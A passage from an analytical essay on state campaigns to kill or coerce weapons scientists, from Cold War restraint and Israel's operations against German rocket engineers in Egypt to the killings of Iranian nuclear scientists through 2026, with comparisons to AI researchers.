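Confining Qian in California delayed any work he could do on missiles for China, and some of what he knew went out of date in the meantime. But it did not remove the danger that officials saw in his departure, and it gave him good reason to help China once he left. Because officials suspected him, the United States also lost the work of a scientist who had served it well. China might have built missiles without him, though it is hard to say how much longer that would have taken.

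After the Soviet Union broke up, Western governments tried a more generous approach. They paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian work so that poverty would not drive them to sell their skills to other states. This can be seen as a form of protection, because foreign governments have less reason to attack a scientist who stays at home and isn't helping anyone build new weapons.

### Why the superpowers did not target each other's scientists

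The Cold War has no famous counterpart to the plot against Heisenberg, and the countries that appear most often on Jordan and Whitlark's list after 1950 were not superpowers. This is odd, since each superpower feared the other's nuclear weapons more than anything else.

A few killings may have stayed secret, especially killings of Soviet scientists. An intelligence service could have made a death look like an accident, and the Soviet Union could hardly have protested publicly about the murder of a scientist from a city it left off the map. A killing in the United States would have been much harder to hide, and a long campaign like Israel's against Iranian scientists would probably have come to light by now.

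Soviet scientists were hard to reach. The Soviet secret police believed they had largely stopped Western services from getting agents into the country in the late 1940s and early 1950s. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but the Americans acted as if it were true, relying increasingly on satellite photographs and radioactive traces from bomb tests. By 1965 the Americans had correctly identified Sarov and every Soviet plant that made the material for bombs, but they often could not tell what was happening inside the buildings. They were also interested in the scientists themselves, because the atomic bomb had made the abilities of a country's scientists important to intelligence services for the first time, as Houghton (2013) explains in *The Principal Uncertainty*. But an assassin would have needed to get much closer to Soviet scientists than American intelligence usually could. AI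 researchers are easier to find because most of them live in ordinary cities.

This does not explain Soviet behaviour, because Soviet agents could reach American scientists. During the war, a scientist from the Berkeley laboratory met officials of the Soviet consulate in San Francisco, and a Soviet agent contacted several employees of the Chicago laboratory. Fuchs went on passing secrets until his arrest in early 1950. The Soviet Union used this access to learn how to build a bomb. Killing Oppenheimer in 1944 would have delayed the work its spies were reporting on, and the Americans would have investigated everyone around him.

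Living scientists were also more useful to the West than dead ones. The Soviet Union knew that most of the German and Austrian specialists in its programme would eventually go home, so it kept them away from weapons work and made them wait two years before leaving. Even so, they gave the West much of its early information about Soviet nuclear sites, staff and technical plans. *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, by the American intelligence officer Henry Lowenhaupt, describes how traces of these scientists helped reveal the early Soviet programme.

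One of the returning specialists was Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium more efficiently than the older method. Back in the West, he patented a centrifuge that the Soviet chief designer, Nikolai Sinev, regarded as a Soviet invention. According to Sinev, Soviet officials decided not to protest because doing so would have revealed that they were using centrifuges themselves. In 1964, the year the Soviet Union finished a full industrial centrifuge plant, a US intelligence estimate still wrongly judged that the country was unlikely to be enriching much uranium this way. An attack on Zippe would have revealed far more than a complaint about his patent. A state that attacks a scientist risks showing its rival which work it considers important.

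Timing probably mattered as much as any of this. The United States already had the bomb in 1945, so by the start of the Cold War the Soviet Union could no longer prevent an American bomb by killing anyone. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, several years earlier than American intelligence had expected, so American leaders had less time to prevent it than they thought. After the test, no assassination could take the bomb away. Neither superpower seems to have been desperate, in Tobey's sense, while it could still have stopped the other's first atomic bomb.

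Fear of retaliation is the most obvious explanation, and it fits the later Cold War well. Each side had scientists to lose, and a killing could have started a crisis between two nuclear powers. The explanation fits the first years less well because the Soviet Union had no atomic bomb until 1949, although its large army in Europe was a serious threat. Poor access and a mistaken sense of security were probably more important reasons for American restraint in those years.

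The superpowers seem to have held back from killing each other's scientists because neither saw enough to gain from it, and such restraint lasts only as long as both sides hold that view. There is little sign that they followed a shared rule. They made nuclear agreements when it suited them, as in 1963 when they agreed to stop testing above ground, but that treaty did not cover scientists. The reported Soviet plan to seize Bohr also counts against such a rule.

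## Foreign engineers in Egypt and Iraq, 1962 to 1990

In 1962, Israel began a campaign of threats and violence against German rocket engineers working for Egypt, at a time when the superpowers were leaving each other's scientists alone. Observers also suspect Israel of killing two specialists who worked for Iraq, an Egyptian in 1980 and a Canadian in 1990. Most of the targets were private employees or foreigners, and several were attacked in countries they did not work for. Many AI researchers are in a similar position, because they work for companies and often live outside their country of birth.

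### The rocket programme

After Egypt's 1956 war with Israel, President Gamal Abdel Nasser decided that rockets could make the two countries military equals. He recruited engineers openly, with advertisements in German and Austrian newspapers in 1958, and two companies owned by an arms dealer, Hassan Kamil, hired up to 600 specialists, according to *Agenten, Wissenschaftler und „Todesstrahlen“* (Riegler, 2014), a study based on Austrian, German and Swiss archives. Most of them built jet aircraft. No more than about 20 Germans worked on the rockets, at a plant near Cairo called Factory 333. Some had worked on the V-2 at Peenemünde, and most came from a badly organised research institute in Stuttgart. West Germany had agreed not to build long-range rockets, so there was little work for them at home.

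In July 1962 Egypt tested its rockets and paraded them through Cairo. Nasser boasted that they could reach just south of Beirut, which put Israel within range. A few weeks later the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, obtained an order in which Wolfgang Pilz, the leading German on the project, requested parts for 900 missiles. *An atmosphere of near panic*, The Jerusalem Post's extract from journalist Ronen Bergman's 2018 history of Israeli assassinations, describes the alarm inside the Mossad. Israeli experts feared that Egypt would arm the missiles with radioactive or chemical warheads.

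That October Otto Joklik, an Austrian who had briefly advised the Egyptian military, approached the Israelis and said that Egypt was planning warheads full of radioactive cobalt and trying to build two atomic bombs. Experts who examined his claims had serious doubts, but too few people in the Mossad listened to them.

Isser Harel, the head of the Mossad, reasoned that Egypt's missile programme would collapse if Israel kidnapped or killed the Germans working on it, because the guidance system barely worked and Egypt could not fix it or start mass production without them. He may have been right that the Germans were hard to replace, but a missile without working guidance was also much less dangerous than he feared. In an estimate from the period, published by the National Security Archive, American intelligence analysts judged that Egypt might deploy a small number of missiles by mid-1964 if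 the West German technicians stayed. They expected the missiles to be inaccurate and carry only about 500 pounds, and they ruled out an Egyptian nuclear weapon for the foreseeable future. An Austrian diplomat reported in 1965 that the poor accuracy did not reassure Israelis, who thought it made no difference to Israel whether a rocket aimed at Tel Aviv hit Haifa instead.

### Intimidation and violence

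The Mossad started with threatening letters, some of them from an Israeli spy who lived among the Germans in Cairo as a wealthy horse breeder. In July 1962 Kamil's wife died in a plane crash in West Germany after he changed his travel plans at the last moment. Riegler includes the crash in his account of the campaign, but its cause is unexplained. In September Heinz Krug, who ran a Munich company that bought equipment for the rocket programme, disappeared. In November a letter bomb addressed to Pilz badly injured his secretary, and a parcel bomb the next day killed five Egyptian workers at Factory 333 and injured ten. In February 1963 Hans Kleinwächter, an electronics specialist, was unhurt when a gunman shot at him in the West German town of Lörrach.

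None of these attacks killed a leading rocket designer. Apart from Krug, a businessman, the known dead were Egyptian factory workers whom Egypt could easily replace.

Krug's case also shows how badly attribution can go wrong. About a week after he vanished, *Interpol Reports Egypt Kidnaped German Rocket Expert in Munich*, a news story from the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, reported that Interpol had established that Egyptian intelligence was responsible. Bergman writes that the Mossad had planted that story. In his account, Harel's men abducted Krug in Munich and took him to Israel, where he refused to talk at first and then talked for months. He gave them enough for what a Mossad report called "an intelligence encyclopedia" of the missile project. He offered to return to Munich as an Israeli agent, but Harel thought this too risky and had him shot.

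Bergman quotes internal Mossad reports and one of the participants, so his version is fairly detailed, but no court has tested it. The journalists Dan Raviv and Yossi Melman claim instead that Otto Skorzeny, a former SS commando, killed Krug near Munich on Israel's behalf. This is hard to believe because the Israeli writers whom Riegler follows date Skorzeny's recruitment to August 1963, eleven months after Krug disappeared. Riegler also warns that many books on the campaign cite little evidence, and that some of their authors are close to the Israeli security services.

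The best evidence comes from a conversation that the Swiss bugged at a hotel in Basel on 2 March 1963. Joklik, who by then was helping the Israelis, and an Israeli named Joseph Ben-Gal met the adult children of the rocket engineer Paul Goercke. Ben-Gal told Goercke's daughter that her father had until the end of the month to quit and return to Germany, and that nobody could guarantee his safety if he stayed. The Swiss arrested Joklik and Ben-Gal.

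A Basel court convicted them of coercion in June but sentenced them to only two months in prison. The judges accepted that Ben-Gal sincerely believed his country was in mortal danger. Switzerland refused to extradite him to West Germany after Israel's foreign minister, Golda Meir, sent assurances that he had taken no part in the attacks there.

### The crisis in Israel

The arrests made the campaign public. Harel had already persuaded three Israeli journalists to investigate the Germans, working partly as spies, and their articles frightened the public by mixing facts with tales of death rays and germ-filled shells. Meir told the Israeli parliament that West Germany could not stand by while Germans once again worked for the destruction of Jews. According to an American government memorandum of 22 March, reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *JFK & Israel's Nuclear Program* (1963), Israel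 was genuinely worried but was also trying to justify what its agents had been doing in Europe.

The panic soon hurt Harel. Shimon Peres, the deputy defence minister, had the armed forces and the defence ministry reassess the threat. They found no evidence that Egypt was working on weapons of mass destruction, and concluded that Joklik was a charlatan. Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion, who was trying to build good relations with West Germany, wanted the attacks to stop. Harel resigned on 25 March, and Ben-Gurion left office three months later. Harel evidently had not weighed the political consequences of Israel's publicity campaign against the engineers. *The effectiveness of coercive intelligence disclosure* (2026), a study of the campaign, concludes that governments should consider such consequences beforehand as well as the operational risks.

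### Threats or jobs

West German officials said they had no legal power to stop citizens from signing private contracts abroad. They also hesitated because a law against the engineers might have pushed Arab states into recognising East Germany, and because they expected Nasser to replace the West Germans with people from the Soviet bloc. The cabinet rejected one change to the passport law in the spring of 1964. That autumn the interior minister promised to reconsider a power to recall Germans from abroad, according to JTA's *Hit Erhard's Delay in Taking Stand on Nazi Scientists in Egypt*.

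On 26 March 1963, the day after Harel resigned, Hans Globke, a senior official in the West German chancellery, suggested finding the engineers other work. By then West Germany was expanding a rocket test site and had joined a European project to build a satellite launcher, so it finally had suitable jobs to offer. JTA's *Germany Reportedly Luring Scientists from Egypt with Higher Pay* carried unconfirmed reports of a quiet government campaign to draw them back. JTA's *German Aircraft Makers Say Scientists in Egypt Seek Return Home* reported that the aircraft company Junkers had already hired missile experts who did not want to extend their contracts in Egypt.

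The timing suggests that the engineers left more for jobs at home than because of the violence. The worst violence was over by March 1963, but the large wave of departures began a year later, in spring 1964, when about 100 specialists left. Goercke was among the rocket engineers who took attractive posts at home. Pilz stayed until 1965, two and a half years after the bomb that injured his secretary. JTA's *Egypt Loses All Major German Missile Experts; Seeks to Replace Them* quotes his lawyer as confirming that Pilz had refused to renew his contract.

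JTA's *Number of German Rocket Experts Reported Increasing in Egypt* reported that more than 120 new German technicians and engineers arrived in Cairo between early December 1964 and early 1965. Their arrival suggests that fear was not driving others out, since it should also have kept newcomers away. In JTA's *Five German Rocket Experts Leave Egypt; 500 Still at Work There*, Germans still in Cairo claimed that two people applied for every vacancy and denied that better pay had lured anyone home, but they had an obvious interest in saying so. The new arrivals are better evidence, though most of them probably worked on aircraft, and the Mossad had mainly threatened the rocket team.

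Egypt was also becoming a bad employer. It fell behind with salaries, quarrelled with Kamil over money, and tried to stop some of the Germans from leaving. JTA's *German Scientists Reported Leaving Cairo; Worked on Rockets* attributed the returns in 1965 to low morale as relations between Egypt and West Germany broke down, Egypt's shortage of hard currency, and financial offers from Germany, not to Israeli threats.

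The threats may still have helped indirectly, by making the German job offers more attractive. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Damocles*, Bergman thinks nearly all the scientists accepted the offers "perhaps in fear for their lives". The Basel scandal also made the engineers a much bigger embarrassment to the West German government, just before Globke made his suggestion. But Israel had also been pressing West Germany diplomatically, so officials might have started looking for jobs for the engineers even without the bombings.

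Job offers probably did more than threats to get the Germans out of Egypt, but the programme failed mainly for other reasons. Riegler blames Egypt's lack of an industrial base, along with technical faults, staff shortages and overspending. The rockets still had no working guidance system in 1965 and played no part in the 1967 war. In 1969 Egypt dismissed its last European aircraft engineers because it was cheaper to buy Soviet fighters.

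By March 1965, some Israeli officials were already telling Austrian diplomats that the engine designer Ferdinand Brandner and his team were not much good, and that Nasser might find better people if they left. Abba Eban, a senior minister, apparently thought it unwise to stop Nasser from wasting his money. Driving away mediocre engineers can help a rival, but the officials admitted that they could hardly tell the Israeli public this.

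### Iraq's nuclear programme

There is much less evidence about the attacks on people working for Iraq. Yahya El-Meshad, an Egyptian nuclear scientist who held a leading post in Iraq's nuclear programme, was murdered in a Paris hotel room on 14 June 1980. Most writers attribute the killing to the Mossad, but nobody has been convicted of it.

The same year, bombs hit the Italian company SNIA Techint, which was supplying the Iraqi programme, and the home of one of its engineers, Mario Fiorelli. Jordan and Whitlark, in their Georgia Tech article, report an allegation that the Mossad planted the bombs to warn Europeans against helping Iraq. If so, the bombs would have served the same purpose as the letters to Cairo, but against a supplier's staff in their own country.

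The attacks did not stop Iraq's nuclear programme. On 7 June 1981, less than a year after El-Meshad's death, Israeli aircraft bombed the reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Israel would have had little reason to bomb it if the earlier attacks had removed the danger. Iraq then worked secretly on enriching uranium until the Gulf War of 1991 and the UN inspections that followed. El-Meshad's death may have delayed the programme, but the air raid came so soon afterwards that nobody can separate the two effects.

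### Gerald Bull

Gerald Bull came closer than the others to being irreplaceable. He was a Canadian artillery designer who had wanted for decades to launch satellites from an enormous gun and had asked one government after another for money. Saddam Hussein's government funded him in 1988, for a project called Babylon. The prototype alone had a barrel 46 metres long.

On 22 March 1990 someone shot Bull dead outside his flat in Brussels. The case remains unsolved. Many people suspect Israel, but Iran also had a motive, because it had recently fought an eight-year war with Iraq.

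Project Babylon stopped in 1990, the year Bull was killed, and never resumed. His killing looks like the clearest success of those described so far, but Iraq could not have finished the guns even if he had lived, because European authorities seized parts of them on their way to Iraq that year. The United Nations destroyed what was left after the Gulf War. Bull's death probably still mattered more than El-Meshad's, because the whole design came from one man's obsession, which is rare for a weapons programme.

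### Why Israel took the risk

Israel's fear of the Egyptian rockets was close to the fear that the argument about AI depends on. Less than twenty years after the Holocaust, Germans were building missiles for a government that opposed Israel's existence, and Harel believed the worst reports about them. His own government soon decided he had exaggerated. The fear is harder to understand in Bull's case, whoever killed him, because an enemy could easily have bombed a gun that size.

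Israel had alternatives to targeting engineers in both countries. In Egypt's case, it could put pressure on West Germany, recruit informants or wait for the programme to fail. In Iraq's, it used its air force in 1981. Harel's campaign only partly fits Tobey's idea of desperation, because Harel acted as if Israel had run out of options while Peres and Ben-Gurion were still pursuing them.

Israel faced a low risk of retaliation. Egypt was already hostile, and West Germany, whose citizens Israel was attacking, was secretly supplying Israel with arms. West Germany never seriously threatened to punish Israel, and in 1965 the two countries opened diplomatic relations. If the United States or China attacked the other's researchers, it could not count on so mild a response.

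### People without a protector

The engineers were legally free to work in Egypt, but that did little to keep them safe. When Israel asked Austria to bring its citizens home from Egypt, the foreign minister, Bruno Kreisky, replied that they had a constitutional right to work where they liked. In August 1965 an Israeli official asked an Austrian diplomat why Austrian ministers were shielding Brandner, an arch-Nazi who, the official said, would have had them killed. The diplomat answered that nobody was shielding Brandner and that he was only using the basic rights everyone had.

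West Germany's police and courts did not prevent Krug's disappearance in Munich or a gunman's attack on Kleinwächter in Lörrach. The West German government wanted the engineers to give up their work, so protecting them was probably not a priority. Egypt wanted them to stay, but could not keep a bomb out of its rocket factory. The Swiss did best, perhaps because they caught Ben-Gal while he was making a threat.

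France, Italy and Belgium also failed to prevent the attacks of 1980 and 1990. El-Meshad was a foreigner in France and Bull in Belgium, and both worked for a third country, Iraq. Iraq had the strongest interest in keeping them alive, but it had no police powers in Paris or Brussels.

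## Iran's nuclear scientists, 2007 to 2026

The scientists who died in Iran were Iranians working in their own country, so leaving was much harder for them than for the German engineers in Egypt, who were foreigners on contract and could go home when they found something better. The campaign against the Iranians began with isolated killings that nobody admitted to, and by 2025 it had become part of an open war. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *We'll Go No More Enriching*, the defence analyst Dino Garner calls it the most comprehensive and deadly campaign of its kind in history. If killing scientists can stop a weapons programme, the effect should be visible in Iran.

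The evidence is biased because both Israel and Iran have reasons to make the dead scientists look important. Israel wants to show that it hit a bomb programme, and Iranian state media want heroes. Iran also insists that its nuclear work is peaceful, so the same man may appear as a weapons designer in one account and a medical researcher in another.

### Covert killings, 2007 to 2020

Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports that Western governments and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, say Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh ran this programme, known as the Amad Plan. He later founded SPND, a defence research organisation that Western governments accuse of preserving the programme's knowledge.

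Garner begins his history with Ardeshir Hosseinpour, a physicist at the Isfahan uranium plant who died in unexplained circumstances in 2007. Between 2010 and 2012, attackers killed four more scientists and wounded a fifth. Many people blamed Israel, but Tobey wrote in January 2012 that it was unclear who was responsible. The number of deaths is also uncertain. Jordan and Whitlark's Georgia Tech article counts ten from 2007 until the war of June 2025, while the Institute for Science and International Security counts six, perhaps because it includes only people it connects with weapons work.

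Much of the Institute's evidence for that connection comes from documents that Israel took from Tehran in 2018. They include records of meetings in August and September 2003, where leaders of the Amad Plan discussed how to shrink the programme, hide what was left and keep their staff. The Institute quotes four speakers, all of whom were later attacked. Masoud Alimohammadi and Majid Shahriari were killed in 2010. Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani narrowly survived an attack that year and became head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization in 2011. In June 2025, Israel killed him and Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi, a physicist who ran one of the country's largest university systems.

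The Institute describes the early killings as disruptive in the short term but manageable in the long term. Fakhrizadeh's death on 27 November 2020, which most observers attribute to Israel, should have done more damage, since Garner argues that he understood how every part of the programme fitted together. Yet SPND carried on under other leaders, and less than five years later Israel considered the danger of an Iranian bomb great enough to go to war. By then Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent used in weapons. Fakhrizadeh's death could hardly have prevented this build-up, since he led the weapons research and had little to do with enrichment. It may have slowed the design work, which outsiders could barely observe.

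### The change in June 2025

On 13 June 2025, the first night of what became a 12-day war, Israel killed nine senior scientists at almost the same moment in their homes in Tehran. The next day the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2025) named them, gave their specialities and called their deaths "a significant blow" to Iran's ability to acquire weapons of mass destruction. Israel also bombed nuclear facilities and air defences, and the United States later struck the three main nuclear sites. Jordan and Whitlark point out that states had previously targeted scientists one at a time and in secret.

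Claiming responsibility for the killings allowed Israel to threaten the surviving scientists directly and frighten them in a way that apparent accidents could not. During the war, Israel used social media to warn a much larger group of scientists that they would die if they worked on nuclear weapons, and it offered rewards and safety to informants.

Israel attacked Iranian scientists in 2025, rather than a few years earlier, in large part because retaliation had become much less of a danger. Israel had badly weakened Hamas and Hezbollah, the armed groups that Iran was expected to use against it, and had destroyed air defences around Tehran. Iran had also lost an ally when the Syrian government fell.

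Diplomacy had not clearly run out. The United States was negotiating with Iran in the months before the first war but had not reached an agreement. *Before winding down the war* (Salem and Shalev, 2026) reports that Iran offered to dilute its enriched uranium before the second war, in February 2026, and that US intelligence had found no evidence that Iran was trying to build a weapon. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, nevertheless spoke of atomic bombs "intended to destroy us". If he believed that, Israel's fear fits Tobey's idea of desperation, but it is much less clear that Israel lacked alternatives.

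### Counting the dead

Israel first named nine scientists killed, and later eleven. TRT World's *Who are the top Iranian military officials and nuclear scientists killed* reported that Reuters had counted at least 14 within days of the first attack. By 15 July 2025 the Institute had found 19 names. Axios' *Israeli officials see "significant" damage to Iran's nuclear facilities* (25 June 2025) reported Israeli officials' claim that Israel had killed "dozens" of scientists, including some from the second rank.

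Garner also writes that dozens were killed, counting both wars. But on 9 July 2026 Netanyahu said Israel had killed 20 nuclear experts in the past year, according to the Chinese newspaper 新京报's *以总理称过去一年杀死伊朗20名核专家* (2026). He probably meant both wars, since he had mentioned only a handful of scientists killed in the second. If so, his figure casts doubt on the claim that Israel killed dozens in 12 days.

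Not all of the 19 people the Institute names have been shown to be targets. Eight of the names came only from Iranian media, and the Institute could not connect any of them with SPND or the Amad Plan. One of the eight was Tahereh Taheri, a chemical engineer. The apparent target of the attack that killed her was her husband, an explosives specialist on Israel's list. The Institute reports that many other relatives also died. The wife of Ali Fouladvand, later SPND's head of research, died in an attack he survived.

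The 19 include two people described as AI specialists. Majid Tajan Jari died after an explosion in a building across from his home, and there is no evidence that Israel targeted him. In a letter, the Iranian government called Mohammadreza Zakarian Amiri, aged 33, a leading AI specialist. The Institute's own search pointed to a scholar of international relations with a similar name, and the Institute could not resolve the conflict.

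A year later Iranian state television blamed the Mossad for the death in France of Ali Ehsanian, a young Iranian AI researcher. PressTV's *Mystery surrounds death of Iranian AI pioneer in France* (2026) argues that his death "fits neatly" into a long Israeli campaign. The accusation is best treated as unverified, because a pattern of earlier killings may justify an investigation but can't establish who, if anyone, killed him.

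### The eleven scientists Israel named

Much more is known about the eleven scientists on Israel's list. All had worked at or with SPND, and the Institute identified nine as veterans of the Amad Plan. Six had expertise in explosives, four in the component that starts the chain reaction, four in instruments for testing weapon parts, and at least three in computer simulation. Several had more than one speciality. Only two had done theoretical work on gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. If the Institute's profiles are right, Israel chose people who could help turn uranium into a weapon over people who could enrich it.

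Their average age was 60. In PBS's *Strike on Iran*, the journalist Nilo Tabrizy reports an expert's view that Israel wanted to destroy the programme's "brain trust", and adds that Iran had been training younger people for a decade or more. Someone who worked on the Amad Plan in 2002 had experience that a recruit of 2020 could not easily get, because Iran had officially closed the programme. But many of these men would have retired soon. Ten of the eleven held university posts, and the Institute says that Abbasi-Davani and his former Amad colleagues used such posts to build a pool of potential recruits for the secret programmes. How much expertise Iran lost depends on how much these men had already passed on.

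Some of the profiles rely on weak evidence. One describes Amir Hossein Feghhi as a leading expert on the power of nuclear explosions, but that claim comes from a Washington think tank citing unnamed Western governments. Israel Hayom's *Iran attempts to hide surviving nuclear scientists from Israel* (2025) describes him as a leading figure in medical uses of radioactive materials. It also quotes an Iranian who criticized the government for failing to protect scientists and said that those killed had done no military work. Both descriptions of Feghhi could be true, since nuclear physics has civilian and military uses.

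Shortly before his death, Abbasi-Davani said on Iranian television that he would work on nuclear weapons if asked. His statement supports Israel's view of him as a future danger, but it also suggests that nobody had yet asked him to work on them.

### The second round in 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. The first wave of strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Hossein Jabal Amelian, the head of SPND. On 12 March Netanyahu said that Israel had "hit a few more" nuclear scientists, according to Republic's *West Asia War*. Defense Mirror's *Israel Killed Two Iranian Nuclear Scientists in Past Days* (2026) reported that he claimed two more deaths later that month. It also lists Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber among the dead of "recent months", but he died in June 2025, so a count based on such reports could easily include him twice.

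Fouladvand died with members of his family on 28 March, nine months after the attack that killed his wife, according to Iran International's *Research chief of Iran suspected nuclear weapons program killed in airstrikes* (2026). Iranian media called him "an ordinary citizen". Salem and Shalev put the death toll from that strike at nine.

By then Israel had expanded its range of targets. An Israeli security source told Salem and Shalev that they included scientists, libraries, archives and laboratories, "and also the ranks that could replace them". They apparently included people as obscure as Mohammad Reza Kia, the young scientist whose funeral Salem and Shalev described. He had published a few research papers and was a doctoral candidate until 2017.

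This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the programme depended on a few irreplaceable people. Garner writes that Israeli intelligence had identified possibly fewer than forty people who knew how to turn enriched uranium into a weapon, and later suggests that perhaps a dozen held the crucial knowledge. Israel killed about a dozen leading people in June 2025. If their skills had died with them, Israel would have had little reason to hunt down junior researchers the following spring. It may have wanted to be thorough, but its choice of targets suggests that it expected younger scientists to replace those it had killed.

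### What Iran lost and what it kept

Former CIA analyst Jim Lamson, now at the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research centre, thinks Iran will replace the scientists who were killed but will struggle to replace their experience. In Fox News' *Slain Iranian nuclear scientists raises alarm over uranium, expertise reaching black market*, he adds that fear may discourage their successors from joining a weapons programme. He says the full effect on Iran's ability to build a weapon "remains unclear".

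Killing scientists does not remove the uranium Iran has already enriched, which is the most important thing it may still have. The IAEA's last figure was 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further and made it into weapons. In March 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said that just over 200 kilograms was probably underground at Isfahan, according to the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Security News and Member Updates Roundup, March 2026* (2026). The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reported that by November inspectors still could not verify the location or condition of any of the 440.9 kilograms.

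Reaching the material and enriching it further might be difficult. Garner says Iran's foreign minister admitted in November 2025 that the country could no longer enrich uranium. A year later, Grossi reported no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the bombed sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. But inspectors had no access to those sites, so this is weak evidence about what Iran might be doing elsewhere.

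It is practically impossible to say how much of the setback came from the scientists' deaths. The bombing of enrichment plants affected the supply of uranium and the killings affected weapon design, but Israel also destroyed the places where designers worked. Lamson's group has identified at least 11 weapons-related sites hit since 2024, including SPND's headquarters and several universities. Weapon design requires both experts and laboratories, so the effects of losing each are hard to separate. Iran may also have held back because its leaders feared another attack or hoped for a settlement, which would have delayed a bomb even if every scientist had lived.

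Official estimates do not help much because they mostly concerned buildings and machines. After the American strikes of June 2025, the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that the bombing had set the programme back by "maybe a few months", according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*. The director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, said that rebuilding the three main sites would take years.

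Ronen Bergman and a colleague reported in ynet's *כך גויסה מערכת הביטחון להגן על מצגי השווא הפוליטיים של המלחמה* (June 2026) that the Israeli prime minister's office had pressed security officials to confirm that the nuclear sites were destroyed, although early Israeli assessments did not support this. They also reported that army officers told the public Iran had no leading nuclear scientists left, when quite a few had survived. The article relies partly on unnamed sources, but it is a good reason to distrust an attacker's claims about its own success.

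### A serious setback or a temporary one?

The Institute makes the most detailed case for a serious setback. It argues that knowledge can be destroyed, contrary to the common saying, because people can forget it, lose it or become too frightened to use it. Because the programme was secret, it says, probably only a few people knew how the most sensitive parts were meant to work together. Israel killed many of those people at once, destroyed a copy of the Amad Plan's archive, and threatened potential replacements. This claim about tacit knowledge is plausible for an advanced warhead.

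But the Institute's documents show that Iran's scientists anticipated this problem. At the meetings in 2003, Tehranchi called for all their work to be documented, and Alimohammadi said that they should gather their records and not lose good staff. Israel took documents from the archive in 2018 and destroyed a copy of it in 2025, so Iran had kept at least one copy and may well have others. This makes it hard to accept Garner's statement that, as far as anyone knows, none of the dead scientists' knowledge survived in writing. Some unwritten skill surely died with them, but a successor with good records would not have to start from the beginning.

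Iran has many scientists who could succeed those killed. The Isfahan nuclear centre alone employs thousands, according to Castanet. After the first attacks, one official claimed that hundreds could replace the dead. The president of Shahid Beheshti University, which lost five scientists, said that their deaths had left a gap that others could fill, but only with time. His admission of a gap is more credible than the official's claim because he had every reason to sound confident.

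How far the loss of scientists sets Iran back also depends on the kind of weapon. Nicole Grajewski, a nuclear specialist at Sciences Po in Paris, told Salem and Shalev in April 2026 that Iran still had the uranium and knowledge for a simpler bomb, and could theoretically move to build one within one to two years. Garner, who thinks recovery will take years, concedes that the loss of personnel would affect a crude bomb least. Their views are compatible, since Israel may have badly delayed an advanced missile warhead while doing much less to prevent a cruder weapon.

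The killings may also have made some Iranians want a bomb more. Seddighi Saber's brother called on Iran to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it has promised not to build nuclear weapons, and said Iran could have had a bomb within two years if it had wanted one. ynet's *‘Dead men walking’* reports that the attacks fuelled similar demands from others. In October 2026, Iranian state television marked a national day for the country's elites by honouring the dead as martyrs (PressTV, *National Elites Day*, 2026). None of this shows that the government has decided to build a bomb. Public anger may have made that decision easier, although the bombing of Iran's cities and the death of its supreme leader must account for much of the anger.

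The campaign's other drawbacks, lost inspections and the possible spread of nuclear expertise, are easier to see. Before June 2025 inspectors visited Iranian sites almost daily, but by November 2026 Iran had shut them out of nearly all its facilities for more than a year and was accusing the United States and Israel of using inspections as cover for attacks. Tobey had warned in his earlier work that killing scientists could have this effect, though here the bombing was probably the main reason. In a report quoted by Fox News, Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association, an American group that works on limiting weapons, also warned that Iranian scientists might sell their expertise to others who want nuclear weapons.

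The evidence suggests that the attacks of June 2025 did more damage than the earlier killings, mainly because they killed many people at once and destroyed their workplaces. Israel still saw a danger afterwards, since it went to war again eight months later. In March 2026 Grossi said he did not believe even this second war could entirely eliminate Iran's nuclear programme (Michigan Public, 2026).

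### Why protection failed

Before June 2025, a single unit of the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, was responsible for protecting the scientists. Bodyguards may deter an attacker on the street, but they can't stop an air strike on a flat. Israel also knew who the scientists were. The UN had put Abbasi-Davani on a public sanctions list in 2007, the United States had sanctioned several others by name, and most of them taught at universities. Secrecy might have protected a junior specialist, but these scientists were already too well known to hide.

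After the first war Iran divided the work of protecting its scientists among several security agencies. According to an Iranian official quoted by ynet, the agencies asked scientists whether they still trusted their bodyguards, and some said no and got new ones. Iran also moved many of the surviving scientists into safe houses, according to Iran International's *Iran moves surviving nuclear scientists to safe houses* (2025), which cites the *Telegraph*. The questions about bodyguards suggest that officials feared Israel had informants inside the protection service, in which case adding guards would also add people who could betray a scientist.

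These changes did not save Jabal Amelian or Fouladvand, even though Fouladvand was so little known that no photograph of him had appeared in public. No one can tell how many others they saved. But a scientist hidden in a safe house can't easily teach students or work with colleagues, so this protection may interrupt the passing on of tacit knowledge that Iran most needs.

Protecting scientists also makes it easier for the state to watch them, as it did at Los Alamos and in the Soviet closed cities. In November 2026 the United States was offering up to $20 million and possible relocation for information about Iran's nuclear work. A scientist who accepted could escape both Israel and the Iranian government, but the offer gave Iranian security officers a reason to suspect people who had done nothing wrong.

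### Iranian threats against technology companies

On 31 March 2026 the Revolutionary Guards threatened to attack the facilities of 18 mostly American companies, including Microsoft, Google, Meta and Nvidia, if there were further assassinations in Iran. They told employees to leave their workplaces "to preserve their lives", according to Business Recorder's *Iran Guards say will target US tech firms if more leaders killed* (2026). bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* reported that the Guards claimed American computing and AI companies were the "primary element" in choosing and tracking people to assassinate. The White House replied that the US military was ready to counter any Iranian attack.

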